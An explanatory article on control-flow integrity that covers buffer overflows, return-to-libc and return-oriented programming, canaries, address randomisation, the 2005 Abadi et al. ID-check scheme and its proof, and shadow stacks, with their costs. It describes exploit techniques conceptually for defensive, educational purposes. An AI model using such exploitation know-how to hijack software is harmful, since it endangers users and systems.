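# Control-flow integrity: keeping programs, and AI agents, on their intended paths

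## How can an attacker take over a running program?

A program has control-flow integrity if it moves between pieces of its own code only along routes fixed in advance, even while an attacker tampers with its data. Abadi, Budiu and colleagues defined this security property and built a way to enforce it in *Control-Flow Integrity* (2005). Compilers, operating systems and processors now include versions of it, and designers of AI agents have borrowed the idea.

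An attacker can take over a running program if the data they send it can control what it does next. A picture file should determine only what appears on the screen. But if the image viewer has certain kinds of bugs, the file can also determine which instructions the viewer executes, and those instructions run with all the permissions of the person who opened the file.

### Memory, calls and returns

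A program in machine code is a row of numbers in memory that encode instructions. The processor holds the address of the current instruction in a register called the instruction pointer, and normally moves on to the instruction that follows in memory. Jumps, calls and returns send it to a different address instead. The order in which the instructions run is the program's *control flow*.

Most transfers are direct, meaning the destination is a constant in the instruction, so an attacker cannot change it without changing the code. Attackers therefore focus on *indirect transfers*, in which the program computes the destination while it runs, often by reading an address from memory.

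The most common indirect transfer is the return. Many parts of a program may call the same function, and when the function finishes, execution has to resume where the call was made. On the x86 processors in most PCs, the call instruction therefore stores a *return address* on the stack, a region of memory that grows with each call and shrinks with each return. The return instruction takes the address from the top of the stack and jumps to it. The stack also holds the function's local variables, including any arrays into which it copies input, so the return address sits a few bytes away from data that an attacker may have supplied.

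Function pointers are the other main source of indirect transfers. A function pointer is a variable that holds the address of a function. A sorting routine, for instance, can take a pointer to a comparison function, so that the same routine can sort numbers or names. Objects in C++ contain a pointer to a table of function addresses, called a *vtable*. The program uses this table to find the right version of a method before calling it.

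All the legitimate moves together form a *control-flow graph*. Its nodes are pieces of code, typically ones that run straight through from first instruction to last, and its edges are the permitted moves between them. In the sorting example, edges lead from the comparison call in the routine to each comparison function the program uses, and from each function back to the instruction after the call. Researchers call an indirect call or jump a *forward edge* and a return a *backward edge*.

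The graph is sparse because, as *Low-Level Software Security by Example* (Erlingsson, Younan and Piessens) points out, any one indirect transfer in a C or C++ program has only a few valid targets. The hardware doesn't restrict transfers to those targets. A C programmer may assume that a function starts at its beginning and returns to its caller, but an x86 processor will jump to whatever address is stored as the target, even one in the middle of an instruction. The attacks below all exploit this difference between the language and the machine.

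### From a memory error to a hijacked program

In C and C++, the programmer must keep every write inside the object it is meant for. Suppose a function joins two strings in an array with room for sixteen characters. If their combined length is greater than that, the copying continues past the end of the array. This is a *buffer overflow*. If the array is on the stack, the memory past its end includes the return address, and an overflow that reaches this address replaces it with part of the input. When the function returns, the processor jumps to the new address.

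In *StackGuard*, Cowan, Pu and colleagues date the notoriety of buffer overflows to the Morris worm of 1988. The Blaster worm still used one in 2003. The code it exploited copied data with hand-written loops instead of library functions widely known to be dangerous, which Erlingsson and colleagues give as one reason that analysis tools and human reviewers had missed the flaw.

Overflows are only one kind of memory error. *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge"), by Szekeres, Payer and colleagues, gives a general model that starts with a pointer becoming invalid. The pointer can leave the bounds of its object, as in an overflow or when a program uses an unchecked number as an array index. It can also still refer to an object's memory after the program has released that memory and reused it for something else. The program then reads or writes through the invalid pointer. A write may replace a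 return address, a function pointer or a vtable pointer. A read may fetch a false code address or disclose memory contents to the attacker. Attackers often use the first error only to corrupt a second pointer, which then lets them write more freely than the original bug did.

For the attack to succeed, the false value must still be the address of code useful to the attacker, the program must use that value in an indirect call, jump or return, and the processor must allow the code at that address to run. Defenders can intervene at any of these points.

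The cleanest way to stop these attacks would be to prevent the memory errors they depend on. But in 2013 Szekeres and colleagues thought it unrealistic to rewrite billions of lines of C and C++ in safer languages. Automatic checks also slowed programs down. SoftBound, a system that records the bounds of every pointer and checks them at each use, slowed programs by 67% on average, and protections that slow programs by more than roughly 10% tend not to be widely used. The defences that did spread therefore allow memory to be corrupted but are designed to keep attackers from exploiting it.

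### Injected code, then borrowed code

*The Geometry of Innocent Flesh on the Bone* (Shacham, 2007) says an attacker must divert the program's control flow and direct it to code that does what the attacker wants. Early attacks did both with a single overflowing input, which contained a small piece of machine code and a false return address pointing to it.

Defenders responded by making data non-executable. A developer known as Solar Designer took the first step with a patch that stopped Linux from executing anything on the stack. A more complete rule followed, called W⊕X ("write xor execute"), under which no part of a program's memory may be both writable and executable. Attackers can still write their code into memory, but the processor won't run it. AMD and Intel added a way to mark memory pages as non-executable to their processors, and Microsoft adopted the rule in Windows XP Service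 Pack 2 as Data Execution Prevention. The rule has almost no effect on speed. One lasting exception is the just-in-time compiler, found in every major browser, which has to write new machine code and then run it.

W⊕X restricts which memory can be executed but not the order in which existing code runs, so attackers turned to *code reuse*. They usually targeted libc, the standard C library, because nearly every Unix program loads it and it contains functions that call the operating system. An attacker who controls the stack can make a program "return" to the start of one of these functions, with arguments the attacker chooses, and then to another. Solar Designer described this return-to-libc technique in 1997, well before W⊕X became common.

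Shacham gives two reasons why the industry adopted W⊕X even though return-to-libc could bypass it. Return-to-libc seemed to allow only a straight sequence of calls, without loops or branches, and the library's maintainers could in principle remove the functions that attackers found most useful. Shacham then showed that neither limit holds. Instead of whole functions, an attacker can use fragments of two or three instructions, each ending in a return. Every return takes the next address from the stack, so a corrupted stack acts as a list of fragments to execute. With enough fragments, the attacker can build loads, stores, arithmetic and conditional branches, and so perform any computation. Shacham named this *return-oriented programming*.

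Many of the fragments are instructions that the compiler never intended. x86 instructions vary in length and nothing marks where one begins, so a processor that starts one byte late reads different instructions. Shacham compares the code to English printed without spaces, in which a reader can find "dress" inside "address" and "head" across the join in "the address". *Return-Oriented Programming*, the fuller account by Roemer, Buchanan and colleagues, shows that the attack does not depend on variable-length instructions by repeating the construction on SPARC, where every instruction has the same length and a fixed alignment. A later variant used no return instructions, so it evaded defences that looked for suspicious use of them.

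Roemer and colleagues acknowledge that the result matters less in practice than it might seem. On an ordinary desktop system, an attacker can reuse a short piece of existing code to have the operating system make some memory executable, and then run injected code. Arbitrary computation from fragments alone matters only on machines that never allow this change, and their examples are a voting machine and the iPhone. Still, the work refuted the assumption that keeping out malicious code would keep out malicious computation.

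### Canaries and randomised addresses

Two other defences came into use alongside W⊕X. The first is the *stack canary*, a value that the compiler places between a function's local arrays and its return address. An overflow that reaches the return address overwrites the canary first, so the function checks the canary just before it returns and halts the program if the value has changed. Canaries slow a program by a few percent at most.

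Canaries offer only narrow protection. When StackGuard, the first well-known canary system, was announced on the Bugtraq security mailing list in December 1997, Newsham (1997) replied that it guarded only the return address and left local variables, global data and the heap (the memory for longer-lived objects) open to overflow. Cowan (1997), a StackGuard designer, agreed the same day but said that it stopped most of the attacks for which he had been able to get scripts. He also quoted Steve Bellovin's recollection of an early Unix in which the login program's "logged in" flag lay next to an input buffer. An overflow there could change the flag without changing any code address, which makes it an early example of a *data-only attack*.

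Canaries also catch only contiguous overwrites, as Carlini, Barresi and colleagues note in *Control-Flow Bending*. A faulty array index can place a value directly on the return address and leave the canary intact. To save time, compilers also checked only functions that looked risky under a heuristic, which missed a function with a serious vulnerability in how Windows handled animated cursors. As protection for return addresses spread, attackers moved to the forward edges. By 2014, attacks typically corrupted vtable and function pointers instead, according to *Enforcing Forward-Edge Control-Flow Integrity in GCC & LLVM*, by Tice, Roeder and colleagues.

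*Address-space layout randomisation* hampers both attacks that inject code and attacks that reuse the program's own code. The operating system loads the program's code, stack and heap at random positions, so an attacker who can overwrite a pointer does not know which address to write. The defence's strength depends on how many positions are possible and whether the chosen ones stay secret.

32-bit systems had too few possible memory locations for address randomisation to reliably stop guessing. Windows Vista chose the starting point of its system libraries from 256 possibilities, so a single blind guess had about a 0.4% chance of being right, and some programs allow many guesses. Shacham, Page and colleagues, in *On the Effectiveness of Address-Space Randomization*, broke into a randomised Apache web server on 32-bit Linux in 216 seconds on average. They also found that re-randomising more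 often adds at most one bit of security, which means it at most doubles the attacker's work.

Guessing addresses is far harder on 64-bit machines, but an attacker who can read the memory layout doesn't need to guess. Randomisation usually shifts each library as a single block, so one leaked address can reveal the position of everything else in it. Memory errors that corrupt pointers can also leak them. Szekeres and colleagues list six exploits from around 2012, against software such as Adobe Flash, Firefox and Internet Explorer, that combined a leak with return-oriented programming to defeat both randomisation and W⊕X. Each exploit diverted the program at an indirect call, which canaries do not protect.

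Abadi and colleagues had argued in 2005 that a defence that depends on a secret fails against an attacker who is lucky, persistent or well informed. An attacker who can read memory is well informed. These defences are still worth keeping, but this weakness is a reason to add further protection. Quarkslab's *Clang Hardening Cheat Sheet Ten Years Later*, a 2026 guide for users of the Clang compiler, notes that its 2016 edition included canaries and randomisation alongside control-flow integrity.

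### A worked example

The 2005 paper contains a small C function that shows how these defences can all be in the wrong place. It finds the median of a list of integers by copying the list, sorting the copy and returning the middle element. With new comments, it reads:

```c
int median(int *data, int len, void *cmp) {
    int tmp[MAX_LEN];                      // room for MAX_LEN integers
    memcpy(tmp, data, len * sizeof(int));  // copies len integers, unchecked
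    qsort(tmp, len, sizeof(int), cmp);     // sorts, using cmp to compare
    return tmp[len / 2];                   // the middle one
}
```

The unsafe line is the call to `memcpy`. The array `tmp` holds `MAX_LEN` integers, and the function copies `len` integers into it without checking that `len` is at most `MAX_LEN`. The original code has a comment that `len` must not exceed this limit, but the program doesn't enforce it. If an attacker supplies a list that is too long, the extra integers overwrite whatever is stored after `tmp` in memory.

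On 32-bit x86 that is first the return address of `median` and then its arguments, including `cmp`, the pointer to the comparison function. The return address and `cmp` are both code addresses, and an attacker could target either. Of the two, canaries protect the return address. `cmp` is the more interesting target because `median` passes it to the library routine `qsort` on the next line, and `qsort` calls it as soon as it has two elements to compare.

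A canary between `tmp` and the return address does get overwritten along the way. But the program checks it only when `median` is about to return, and by then `qsort` has already called the corrupted pointer. (Later compilers closed this particular route by copying a function's arguments to a place below its arrays, out of the overflow's reach. Abadi and colleagues also built exploits that went through the heap and through vtables.)

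Making data non-executable does not help either, because `cmp` can point to existing code. In the exploits that Abadi and colleagues built, it points to a few bytes inside a library function, which must be executable for the program to work. Those bytes lead to more existing code. The protection would stop the attack if `cmp` pointed into the attacker's list of integers, since that list is data. The exploits worked on Windows XP Service Pack 2 with the processor's protection against executing data switched on. Windows Vista added randomised addresses, which would have made those bytes harder to find as long as the layout stayed secret.

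The first stage of such an attack uses only instructions that are already in the program or its libraries, but it reaches them by a path that isn't in the program's control-flow graph. In the graph, the comparison call inside `qsort` leads only to comparison functions, but the attack sends it into the middle of an unrelated function. Checking the call's target against the graph before the processor jumps would stop the attack at its first step, and the check would not depend on keeping anything secret.

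## What does control-flow integrity guarantee, and under what assumptions?

Abadi and colleagues require execution to follow a path in a control-flow graph determined ahead of time. Direct transfers have constant destinations, which a tool can compare with the graph before the program starts, so only indirect transfers need a check each time they run. In the 2005 scheme, every permitted destination carries a number, its *ID*. A few instructions before each indirect transfer compare the number at the actual destination with the ID required by the graph and halt the program if they differ.

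The policy does not specify how the graph is produced. A compiler can derive it from source code, or a separate tool can derive it from the binary, as Abadi and colleagues did in their experiments. A developer can also run the program and record the moves it makes, or write down the permitted moves as an explicit security policy.

The guarantee is relative to this graph. If the graph lacks an edge that the program legitimately uses, the program will halt during normal operation. If it contains an edge that the program never needs, an attacker may use that edge. Real graphs contain such surplus edges, but even a crude graph blocks some attacks. A graph that lets every indirect call reach the start of every function still rules out a jump into the middle of one, which is how the attack on `median` began.

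### The attacker

Abadi and colleagues assume an attacker who fully controls the program's data memory and can replace any return address, function pointer or variable between any two instructions. The attacker can also read all of memory, so the defence cannot depend on a secret. But the attacker cannot write to the program's code, set the instruction pointer directly or change the few registers that the checks use.

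Many bugs give an attacker much less power than this, and the authors concede that the model may look pessimistic. They chose it partly because it is clear and easy to reason about, whereas a weaker model would have to specify which bytes an attacker can reach, and that depends on the bug. The assumption is also fairly realistic, since memory errors often let attackers write to arbitrary addresses before they divert execution. It also covers an attacker who already controls one thread or module inside the program.

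The design of the checks depends on the assumed attacker. Engineers working on fault tolerance had already put identifying numbers into code to detect when a random hardware error sent execution to the wrong place. In the scheme most similar to control-flow integrity, the checks sat at the destinations of jumps, so a jump into the middle of a function would skip a check at its start. That may be acceptable when errors are random and the aim is to catch most of them, but an attacker would deliberately jump past the check. Abadi and colleagues therefore put their checks before the jump.

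### What the checks rely on

The checks do not depend on the integrity of data memory, but they do need three other things to be true.

**IDs must be unique.** An ID's bit pattern must not occur anywhere in code memory except in the IDs and the checks. If a constant in an unrelated function equaled the ID of the comparison functions, the check would accept a jump to that spot, although the graph has no such edge. This assumption is the easiest to satisfy, because 32 bits allow over four billion patterns and a tool can choose new ones whenever someone installs or updates software.

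Control-flow integrity assumes **non-writable code**. If attackers could change the program's code, they could overwrite a check or add an ID wherever they wanted to jump. Most systems already prevented such changes in 2005, except while a program was loading libraries or generating code as it ran.

**Data must not be executable.** Otherwise, an attacker who controls data memory could write the expected ID there, followed by new instructions, and a jump to that place would pass the check. Abadi and colleagues mention that choosing the IDs at random could remove this assumption if the attacker did not learn them, but they reject this option because it would again make the defence depend on a secret.

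The W⊕X rule supplies both non-writable code and non-executable data, so control-flow integrity builds on that earlier defence and does not replace it.

The program copies the jump's destination from memory into a register, checks it there and jumps to the address in the register. If the program read the destination from memory again after checking it, an attacker could change the value in between and defeat the check. Operating systems keep the registers of different threads separate, so a hostile thread cannot alter the copy. The protection fails if a program switches between threads itself and reloads those registers from data memory.

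The guarantee also fails if the program can make system calls that break its assumptions, for instance by making data executable. Control-flow integrity helps prevent this by limiting where the program can make system calls, and a developer can add a check at each of those places that the program cannot jump over.

The guarantee and its assumptions are harder to maintain for programs that load or generate code while running. Abadi and colleagues argued that most software is fairly static. Even the Apache web server, which accepts extensions, has configuration files that fix the list of loadable modules before it starts. This argument does not cover just-in-time compilers, and in 2005 the researchers were still working on an extension for generated code.

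### A machine with an attacker in it

Abadi, Budiu and colleagues (2005), in *A Theory of Secure Control Flow*, prove the guarantee for a small imaginary machine. The machine's state has four parts: code memory *Mc*, data memory *Md*, 32 registers *R*, and the program counter *pc* (the instruction pointer). Only the checks use registers r0, r1 and r2. One of the machine's ten instructions, `label`, does nothing except hold an ID.

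The machine can move from one state to the next in two ways. In a *normal step* it executes the instruction at *pc*. An addition, for example, puts a sum into a register and advances *pc* by one. An indirect jump sets *pc* to the value in a register, but only if that value is an address in code memory. Otherwise the machine has no next step and is stuck. Similarly, a store instruction can write only to data memory. These rules make data non-executable and code non-writable.

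An *attack step* has a single rule:

(*Mc* | *Md*, *R*₀₋₂ | *R*₃₋₃₁, *pc*) → (*Mc* | *Md*′, *R*₀₋₂ | *R*₃₋₃₁′, *pc*)

The primes mark the parts that an attack step can change to any value, which are all of data memory and 29 of the registers. An attack step cannot change code memory, the three reserved registers or the program counter. Attack steps can happen at any point and any number of times.

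The theorem applies to programs that meet a few conditions. Every permitted destination of an indirect jump must hold a `label` with the right ID, and no other place in the code may hold a `label`. This is the model's version of unique IDs. Every indirect jump must also come at the end of this sequence, shown here with comments added:

```text
addi r0, rs, 0       copy the destination into r0
ld   r1, r0(0)       load the word stored at that destination
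movi r2, IMM         load the label that the graph calls for
bgt  r1, r2, HALT    halt if the found label is greater
bgt  r2, r1, HALT    halt if the expected label is greater
jmp  r0              the labels are equal, so jump
```

Direct jumps and branches may target the start of this sequence but not a later point in it. `HALT` is the address of an illegal instruction at the end of the program, where the machine gets stuck.

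The graph must also meet a condition: the sets of destinations allowed for any two indirect jumps must be either identical or completely separate, because each destination carries only one ID. If two sets partly overlap, a tool can either duplicate some of the code or add edges until the sets match, which loosens the policy.

A simple verifier can confirm that the finished program meets the conditions on its code. The tool that inserts the checks is much more complicated, but a bug in it cannot weaken the guarantee, because the verifier would reject any output that violates those conditions.

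### The theorem and its proof

Suppose a program meets these conditions for some graph and starts at address 0. Normal and attack steps can occur in any order. The theorem then guarantees that, in every execution *S*₀ → *S*₁ → … → *Sₙ*, each step from *Sᵢ* to *Sᵢ*₊₁ is either an attack step that leaves *pc* unchanged or a step that takes *pc* to a successor that the graph allows.

Code that can't be reached by any path in the graph therefore never runs, whatever the attacker writes into memory. If the graph has no path to `system`, the Unix library routine that runs a command, an attacker cannot make the program call `system`.

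The proof is by induction. It assumes that execution has followed the graph so far and shows that the next step does too. By definition, attack steps do not change *pc*. Additions, loads, stores and direct jumps have fixed successors, and the graph must list exactly those, so the only case left to prove is the indirect jump.

For this case the proof uses an invariant, a fact about r0, r1 and r2 that holds whenever the machine is inside a check sequence. Execution has followed the graph so far, and edges from outside enter the sequence only at its start, so the machine must have run the sequence from the beginning. Attack steps cannot change the three registers. When the machine reaches `jmp r0`, r1 therefore still contains the word loaded from the address in r0, and the comparisons have established that this word is the expected label. The jump cannot happen if that address is in data memory.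 If it is in code memory, the label is still there, because code memory never changes. Only permitted destinations have that label, so the jump follows the graph.

A second theorem reaches the same conclusion for machines whose hardware does not separate code from data. It requires extra instructions that keep every store inside data memory and every indirect jump inside code memory. Control-flow integrity depends on these instructions, and it also prevents an attacker from jumping past them. The proof avoids circular reasoning by covering both kinds of check in a single induction.

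### Three steps of an execution

Suppose a sorting routine makes its comparison through an indirect jump at address 15, with the check sequence starting at address 10. The graph allows the jump to go to address 40, where a function for ascending order begins, or address 60, where one for descending order begins. Both addresses have the same ID. Address 90 holds a library function that the routine should never reach. The program has put 40 into register r5, and the check has copied it to r0 and is about to make its last comparison.

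| Step | What happens | *pc* afterwards | r0 | r5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 14 | 40 | 40 |
| 1, normal | The last comparison finds the labels equal | 15 | 40 | 40 |
| 2, attack | The attacker rewrites data memory and puts 90 into r5 | 15 | 40 | 90 |
| 3, normal | The machine executes `jmp r0` | 40 | 40 | 90 |

The attack comes between the check and the jump, but it cannot redirect the jump because the program jumps to the address in r0, which the attacker cannot change. The attack could work if the program jumped to the address in r5 instead.

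If the attacker had put 90 into r5 before the sequence began, the check would have copied 90 into r0, found the wrong word there and halted the program. If the attacker had chosen 60, the check would have passed and the routine would have sorted the list in the wrong order.

### What the theorem leaves out

A wrongly sorted list may be harmless, but the example shows how limited the guarantee is. An attacker can make the program take a path it would not otherwise have taken, even though every step follows an edge of the graph. Similarly, a function called from several places may return to any of them unless a shadow stack keeps a protected record of the actual caller.

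An attacker can sometimes succeed without leaving the program's permitted paths. Abadi and colleagues examined several well-known exploits by hand and concluded that control-flow integrity would have stopped most of them, including the Blaster and Slammer worms. It would not have stopped Nimda, a worm that exploited the incorrect parsing of input such as web addresses to launch a command shell. The attacked software could already start other programs, so the attack did not have to leave the control-flow graph. The theorem also does not guarantee that a program will keep running, because an attacker can shut it down by causing a check to fail.

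The imaginary machine is also much simpler than an x86 processor. Each of its instructions fills one word, so a jump can never land in the middle of one. The proof does not cover the x86 implementation, which has to prevent such jumps. Abadi and colleagues thought an x86 proof was possible but would be laborious and might add little. One obstacle was that nobody had a complete formal specification of the processor.

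The model has no threads, virtual memory or dynamic linking either. Threads are probably the least serious omission, because one thread affects another much as an attack step does. It can change data memory at any time, but not the other thread's registers. Dynamic linking is harder to fit in because it adds code, and therefore new nodes and edges in the control-flow graph, after the program has started.

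### Earlier work

Several groups had come close to this idea before 2005. In March 2003 PaX, a project that hardens Linux against memory errors, published notes on its future plans that divided attacks into those that run new code, those that run existing code out of its original order, and those that run existing code in its original order but with data the attacker chose. Control-flow integrity targets attacks that change the order, which Nimda did not do.

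The notes also sketch a check for returns. After each call, the compiler would place a number derived from the called function's declared type, and the function would look for that number before returning. This is close to an ID-check, but PaX presented it only as a plan and expected some attacks to get through. Its developers suspected that preventing every change of order might run into the halting problem, the impossibility of predicting in general what a program will do. A graph fixed in advance avoids this difficulty because it only has to include all the legitimate paths, not predict which one a particular run should take.

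*Program shepherding* was closer still to control-flow integrity. In *Secure Execution Via Program Shepherding*, Kiriansky, Bruening and Amarasinghe (2002) describe a system that runs a program from a cache of copied code and checks every control transfer against a policy. They too assume an attacker who can write anywhere in the program's memory. A policy can leave returns unrestricted, limit them to instructions that follow a call, or allow them only to the actual caller. In *Execution Model Enforcement Via Program Shepherding*, Kiriansky and colleagues (2003) add an analysis that builds a policy for each program, strict enough to prevent all deviations from its control-flow graph. This is essentially the property that Abadi and colleagues defined two years later.

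Abadi and colleagues cite the 2002 paper but not the 2003 one. They point out that the 2002 policy was not control-flow integrity as they define it, and they consider the machinery behind it complex and therefore harder to trust. Kiriansky and colleagues report that this machinery causes little or no slowdown, but Abadi and colleagues say it slowed one benchmark, a chess program, by more than 100% on Windows, compared with 45% for their own checks.

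Other researchers had used control-flow graphs to detect intrusions. Their monitors watched a program's system calls and raised an alarm at any sequence the program's graph did not allow. Gao, Reiter and Song (2004) built such a model from observed runs, without analysing the program's code, and it still accepted only sequences consistent with the graph. But these monitors check a program only when it calls the operating system, while control-flow integrity restricts every instruction.

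The clearest novelty of the 2005 work was its proof, particularly the attack step, which its authors count among their main formal contributions. Research on type-safe languages and on code that carries its own safety proof had already produced theorems that restricted control flow, but these typically assumed that only the program itself would change its data. A single memory error elsewhere in the process can break that assumption.

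## How does a program check its own jumps while it runs?

A rewriting tool adds the checks to a program before it runs. To show where they go, Abadi and colleagues use a function that sorts one array in ascending order and another in descending order. With new variable names and comments, it reads:

```c
bool lt(int m, int n) { return m < n; }   // less than
bool gt(int m, int n) { return m > n; }   // greater than

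void sort2(int first[], int second[], int size) {
    sort(first, size, lt);    // ascending
    sort(second, size, gt);   // descending
}
```

`sort` takes a pointer to a comparison function and calls that function whenever it needs to compare two elements. The two calls from `sort2` to `sort` are direct, so they need no check. The other transfers are indirect, and each must find a particular ID at its destination:

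| Indirect transfer | Permitted destinations | ID |
|---|---|---|
| `sort` calls the comparison function | The start of `lt` or `gt` | 17 |
| `lt` or `gt` returns | The point in `sort` just after that call | 23 |
| `sort` returns | The point in `sort2` just after either call to `sort` | 55 |

The numbers are arbitrary, and each one marks an *equivalence class*, a set of destinations that the check treats as interchangeable. Two destinations are equivalent if exactly the same indirect transfers may lead to them. `lt` and `gt` are equivalent because the comparison call in `sort` may reach either one, and no other indirect transfer in the example leads to them.

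A function needs an ID at its start only if the program calls it through a pointer, so `sort` doesn't have one. But every call, even a direct one, needs an ID just after it, because the called function will return there using an address from the stack. As a result, most of the checks a program runs are on returns. Abadi and two of his co-authors later counted the checks in a simulation and found about a hundred checked returns for every checked indirect call.

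### One permitted jump and one blocked jump

While `sort` works on the first array, its pointer holds the address of `lt`. The program copies this address into a register, finds 17 at the start of `lt` and makes the call. After `lt` compares the two numbers, it loads its return address, finds 23 at that address and jumps back into `sort`.

Suppose an attacker uses a memory error to replace the pointer with the address of the library routine `system`. The graph has no edge from the comparison call to `system`, so `system` doesn't carry the ID 17. The check fails, and the program halts before it runs any of `system`.

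The program checks returns the same way. If the attacker changes the return address of `lt` to one of the marked points in `sort2`, the check finds 55 instead of 23 and halts the program, even though `sort` itself may return to that point. But the attacker could still replace `lt` with `gt`, because both functions have the label 17.

### The check in machine code

On an x86 processor, the check takes only a few instructions. The program loads the destination address into a register and compares the four-byte ID stored there with the expected one. If they differ, the program jumps to an error routine, which in the 2005 prototype ends the program through a Windows mechanism for reporting security violations. If they match, it jumps to the address in the register.

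x86 has no instruction that simply holds a label, so the ID has to go somewhere harmless. One option is to store it as data just before the destination's first real instruction and have the check skip over it. The prototype instead puts the ID inside a *prefetch* instruction, which suggests to the processor that it may soon need a certain memory address. The processor can run this instruction without changing the program's results.

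The check also has to contain the expected ID, so the same bit pattern occurs there and an attacker could direct a jump to the check itself. Abadi and colleagues describe how to avoid this by storing a number one lower than the ID and adding one while the program runs. In their prototype, they use the simpler comparison and accept that an attacker could make a check jump to itself forever. They do not consider this serious, since an attacker who controls all of data memory probably has other ways to hang the program.

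Returns need more rewriting than calls. The x86 return instruction reads the address from the stack and jumps to it in a single step, so the program can't check the address in between. The tool therefore replaces each return with instructions that load the address into a register, check it there and jump to it.

This protection lasts only as long as the value stays in the register. Processors have few registers, so compilers often save a register's contents on the stack and restore them later. Abadi and colleagues warned in their theory paper that the registers used by the checks must not "spill" into memory like this. Ten years later, in *Losing Control*, Conti, Crane and colleagues found that GCC and LLVM sometimes spilled values used by the forward-edge checks that Tice and colleagues had added to both compilers. Conti and colleagues used this to bypass the checks in Chromium, the open-source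 browser on which Chrome is based, and wrote a patch for the LLVM version.

They also found an indirect transfer that a program cannot check for itself. On 32-bit Windows, a program that called the operating system left its return address on its own stack, where another thread could change it before the kernel used it to resume the program. Neither attack contradicts the 2005 theorem, which assumes protected registers and does not model an operating system. But both show how easily a real system can fail to meet the theorem's assumptions.

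### Rewriting a program and verifying the result

The prototype used Vulcan, a Microsoft tool that rewrites compiled x86 programs without their source code. Adding instructions moves everything after them, so the tool has to correct addresses throughout the program. It also has to find registers that the checks can use without overwriting a value the program still needs. The usual conventions for calls and returns leave suitable registers free in almost all cases. Abadi and colleagues found only about a dozen functions, mostly handwritten library code, in which the tool had to preserve extra state.

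As in the theoretical model, a separate verifier guards against bugs in the rewriting tool. The work has four stages:

1. An analysis produces the control-flow graph.
2. The rewriting tool inserts IDs and checks.
3. When someone installs or updates the program, another step can change the IDs to keep them unique.
4. When the program loads, the verifier examines the finished machine code.

The verifier checks that direct jumps go where the graph allows, that the IDs and checks are in the right places, and that no ID occurs anywhere else.

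In the technical-report version of their paper, Abadi and colleagues describe an error that the verifier would catch but every ordinary test could miss. An optimisation might produce two checks that look for the same ID but use different registers. In their prototype, a jump can land on a check, so an attacker might be able to use one check to bypass the other.

This arrangement lets engineers optimise the checks aggressively without trusting each optimisation. They still have to trust the verifier, and it cannot check whether the graph is good.

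### Destinations that only partly overlap

In the sorting example, the classes fit the graph exactly, but in object-oriented programs they often don't. Suppose the type `Shape` and the more specific type `Circle` each have their own method that produces a text description. A call on a `Circle` can reach only the `Circle` method, but a call on a `Shape` can reach either, because a circle is also a shape. The two methods are not equivalent, since the call on a `Circle` can reach only one of them.

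If each destination has only one ID, the simplest solution is to give both methods the same ID. The call on a `Circle` can then also reach the general `Shape` method, although the original graph has no such edge. Abadi and colleagues suggest several ways to avoid this loss of precision. A tool can put more than one ID at a destination, or compare only some of an ID's bits. It can also copy code, so that two copies of the string-copying function `strcpy`, for instance, can return to places with different IDs. Making a separate copy of a function for almost every call, however, would make programs very large.

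They considered the looser solution good enough in many cases, even when it used only two IDs, one for the starts of functions and one for the points after calls.

Hardware can represent overlapping sets without merging them. *Architectural Support for Software-Based Protection* (Budiu, Erlingsson and Abadi, 2006) describes a processor in which each checked jump stores its expected label in a special register. The processor then raises an error on any instruction other than a label instruction until it reaches the matching label, which clears the register. A shared destination can therefore begin with several labels in a row, one for each group of jumps that may reach it. In the `Shape` example, the `Circle` method would have two labels and the general method only one.

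### Why returns need a shadow stack

`sort` may return to either of two places in `sort2`, and both have the ID 55. Suppose `sort` has just finished with the first array and an attacker changes its return address to the point after the second call. The check finds 55 and allows the jump, so `sort2` finishes without sorting the second array. If the attacker instead makes the second call return to the point after the first, the program sorts the second array again, and the attacker can repeat this indefinitely.

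Better IDs would not solve the problem. Both return edges belong in the graph because the program legitimately uses both. The correct one at any moment depends on the most recent call, which a fixed graph does not record. Copying `sort` for each call would work here, but not for recursive functions, which can call themselves any number of times.

The program therefore needs a record that changes as it runs. A *shadow stack* is a second stack that holds return addresses in memory the attacker cannot modify. Each call adds an address to it, and each return removes one. In the sorting example, the first call to `sort` saves the address of the instruction after the call, so `sort` returns there whatever the attacker has written on the ordinary stack.

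The ordinary stack already contains the same addresses, so the protection depends entirely on keeping the shadow stack's copy safe. Abadi and colleagues did this with 32-bit x86 *segments*, which are regions of memory that a program reaches through special registers. They put the shadow stack in its own segment and reached it through a segment register that Windows applications otherwise didn't use. Startup code shrank the ordinary segments so that they no longer covered the shadow stack. The verifier checked that only the code added at calls and returns used the shadow stack's register.

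This protection requires control-flow integrity. The bytes of an instruction that changes a segment register may occur by chance inside a longer instruction, and an attacker who could jump there might gain access to the shadow stack. The checks on indirect calls and jumps prevent that jump. The shadow stack, in turn, makes the ID-checks on returns unnecessary, because each return uses the protected address directly.

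Other designs compare the two copies and halt if they differ. Burow, Zhang and Payer (2019), in *Shining Light on Shadow Stacks*, argue that this adds no protection against hijacking, since the attacker cannot choose the destination either way. However, the comparison reveals a corrupted address immediately, which is useful when testing software.

The timing of the protected copy also matters. In the 2005 design, the calling code writes the return address to the shadow stack as a constant, so an attacker has no chance to alter it. Many later designs let the called function copy the address from the ordinary stack, which is easier to combine with unprotected code. On x86, this leaves a gap of one instruction in which another thread could change the address. Burow and colleagues think the gap is very hard to exploit, but Microsoft withdrew a similar design, Return Flow Guard, after its own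 security testers found a practical attack on a gap at the end of functions.

When an error occurs, a C++ program may leave several functions at once to reach the code that handles it. The shadow stack must then drop the same number of entries, or the next legitimate return will go wrong. A recursive function can put the same return address on the stack many times, so the address alone isn't enough to find the right entry. Burow and colleagues therefore store the position of the ordinary stack along with each address.

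A protected record can support stricter rules than matching returns to calls. Abadi and colleagues suggest that a program could keep a history of its transfers and use it to check, for example, that one function is never called more often than another. They did not test such rules, and thought that even the simplest form of control-flow integrity would be effective against outside attackers trying to take over a program.

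### What the checks cost

Abadi and colleagues measured the slowdown on programs from SPEC2000, a standard set of benchmarks that includes compression tools, a compiler and a chess program. They used a 1.8 GHz Pentium 4 with 512 MB of memory, running Windows XP in a mode that switches off most background software. They compiled the programs with Microsoft's C++ compiler at full optimisation and averaged three runs for each result.

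With ID-checks on all indirect transfers, the benchmarks took 16% longer on average. The slowdown ranged from 0% to 45%, and the chess program slowed the most. The rewritten programs were 8% larger on average, and building each graph and inserting the checks took about ten seconds.

Adding the shadow stack raised the average slowdown to 21%. This figure includes the checks on calls and jumps but not the ID-checks on returns, which the shadow stack replaces. The compression program gzip slowed by 5% and the compiler gcc by 11%. Earlier shadow stacks with comparable protection had slowed these two programs by 729% and 1900%.

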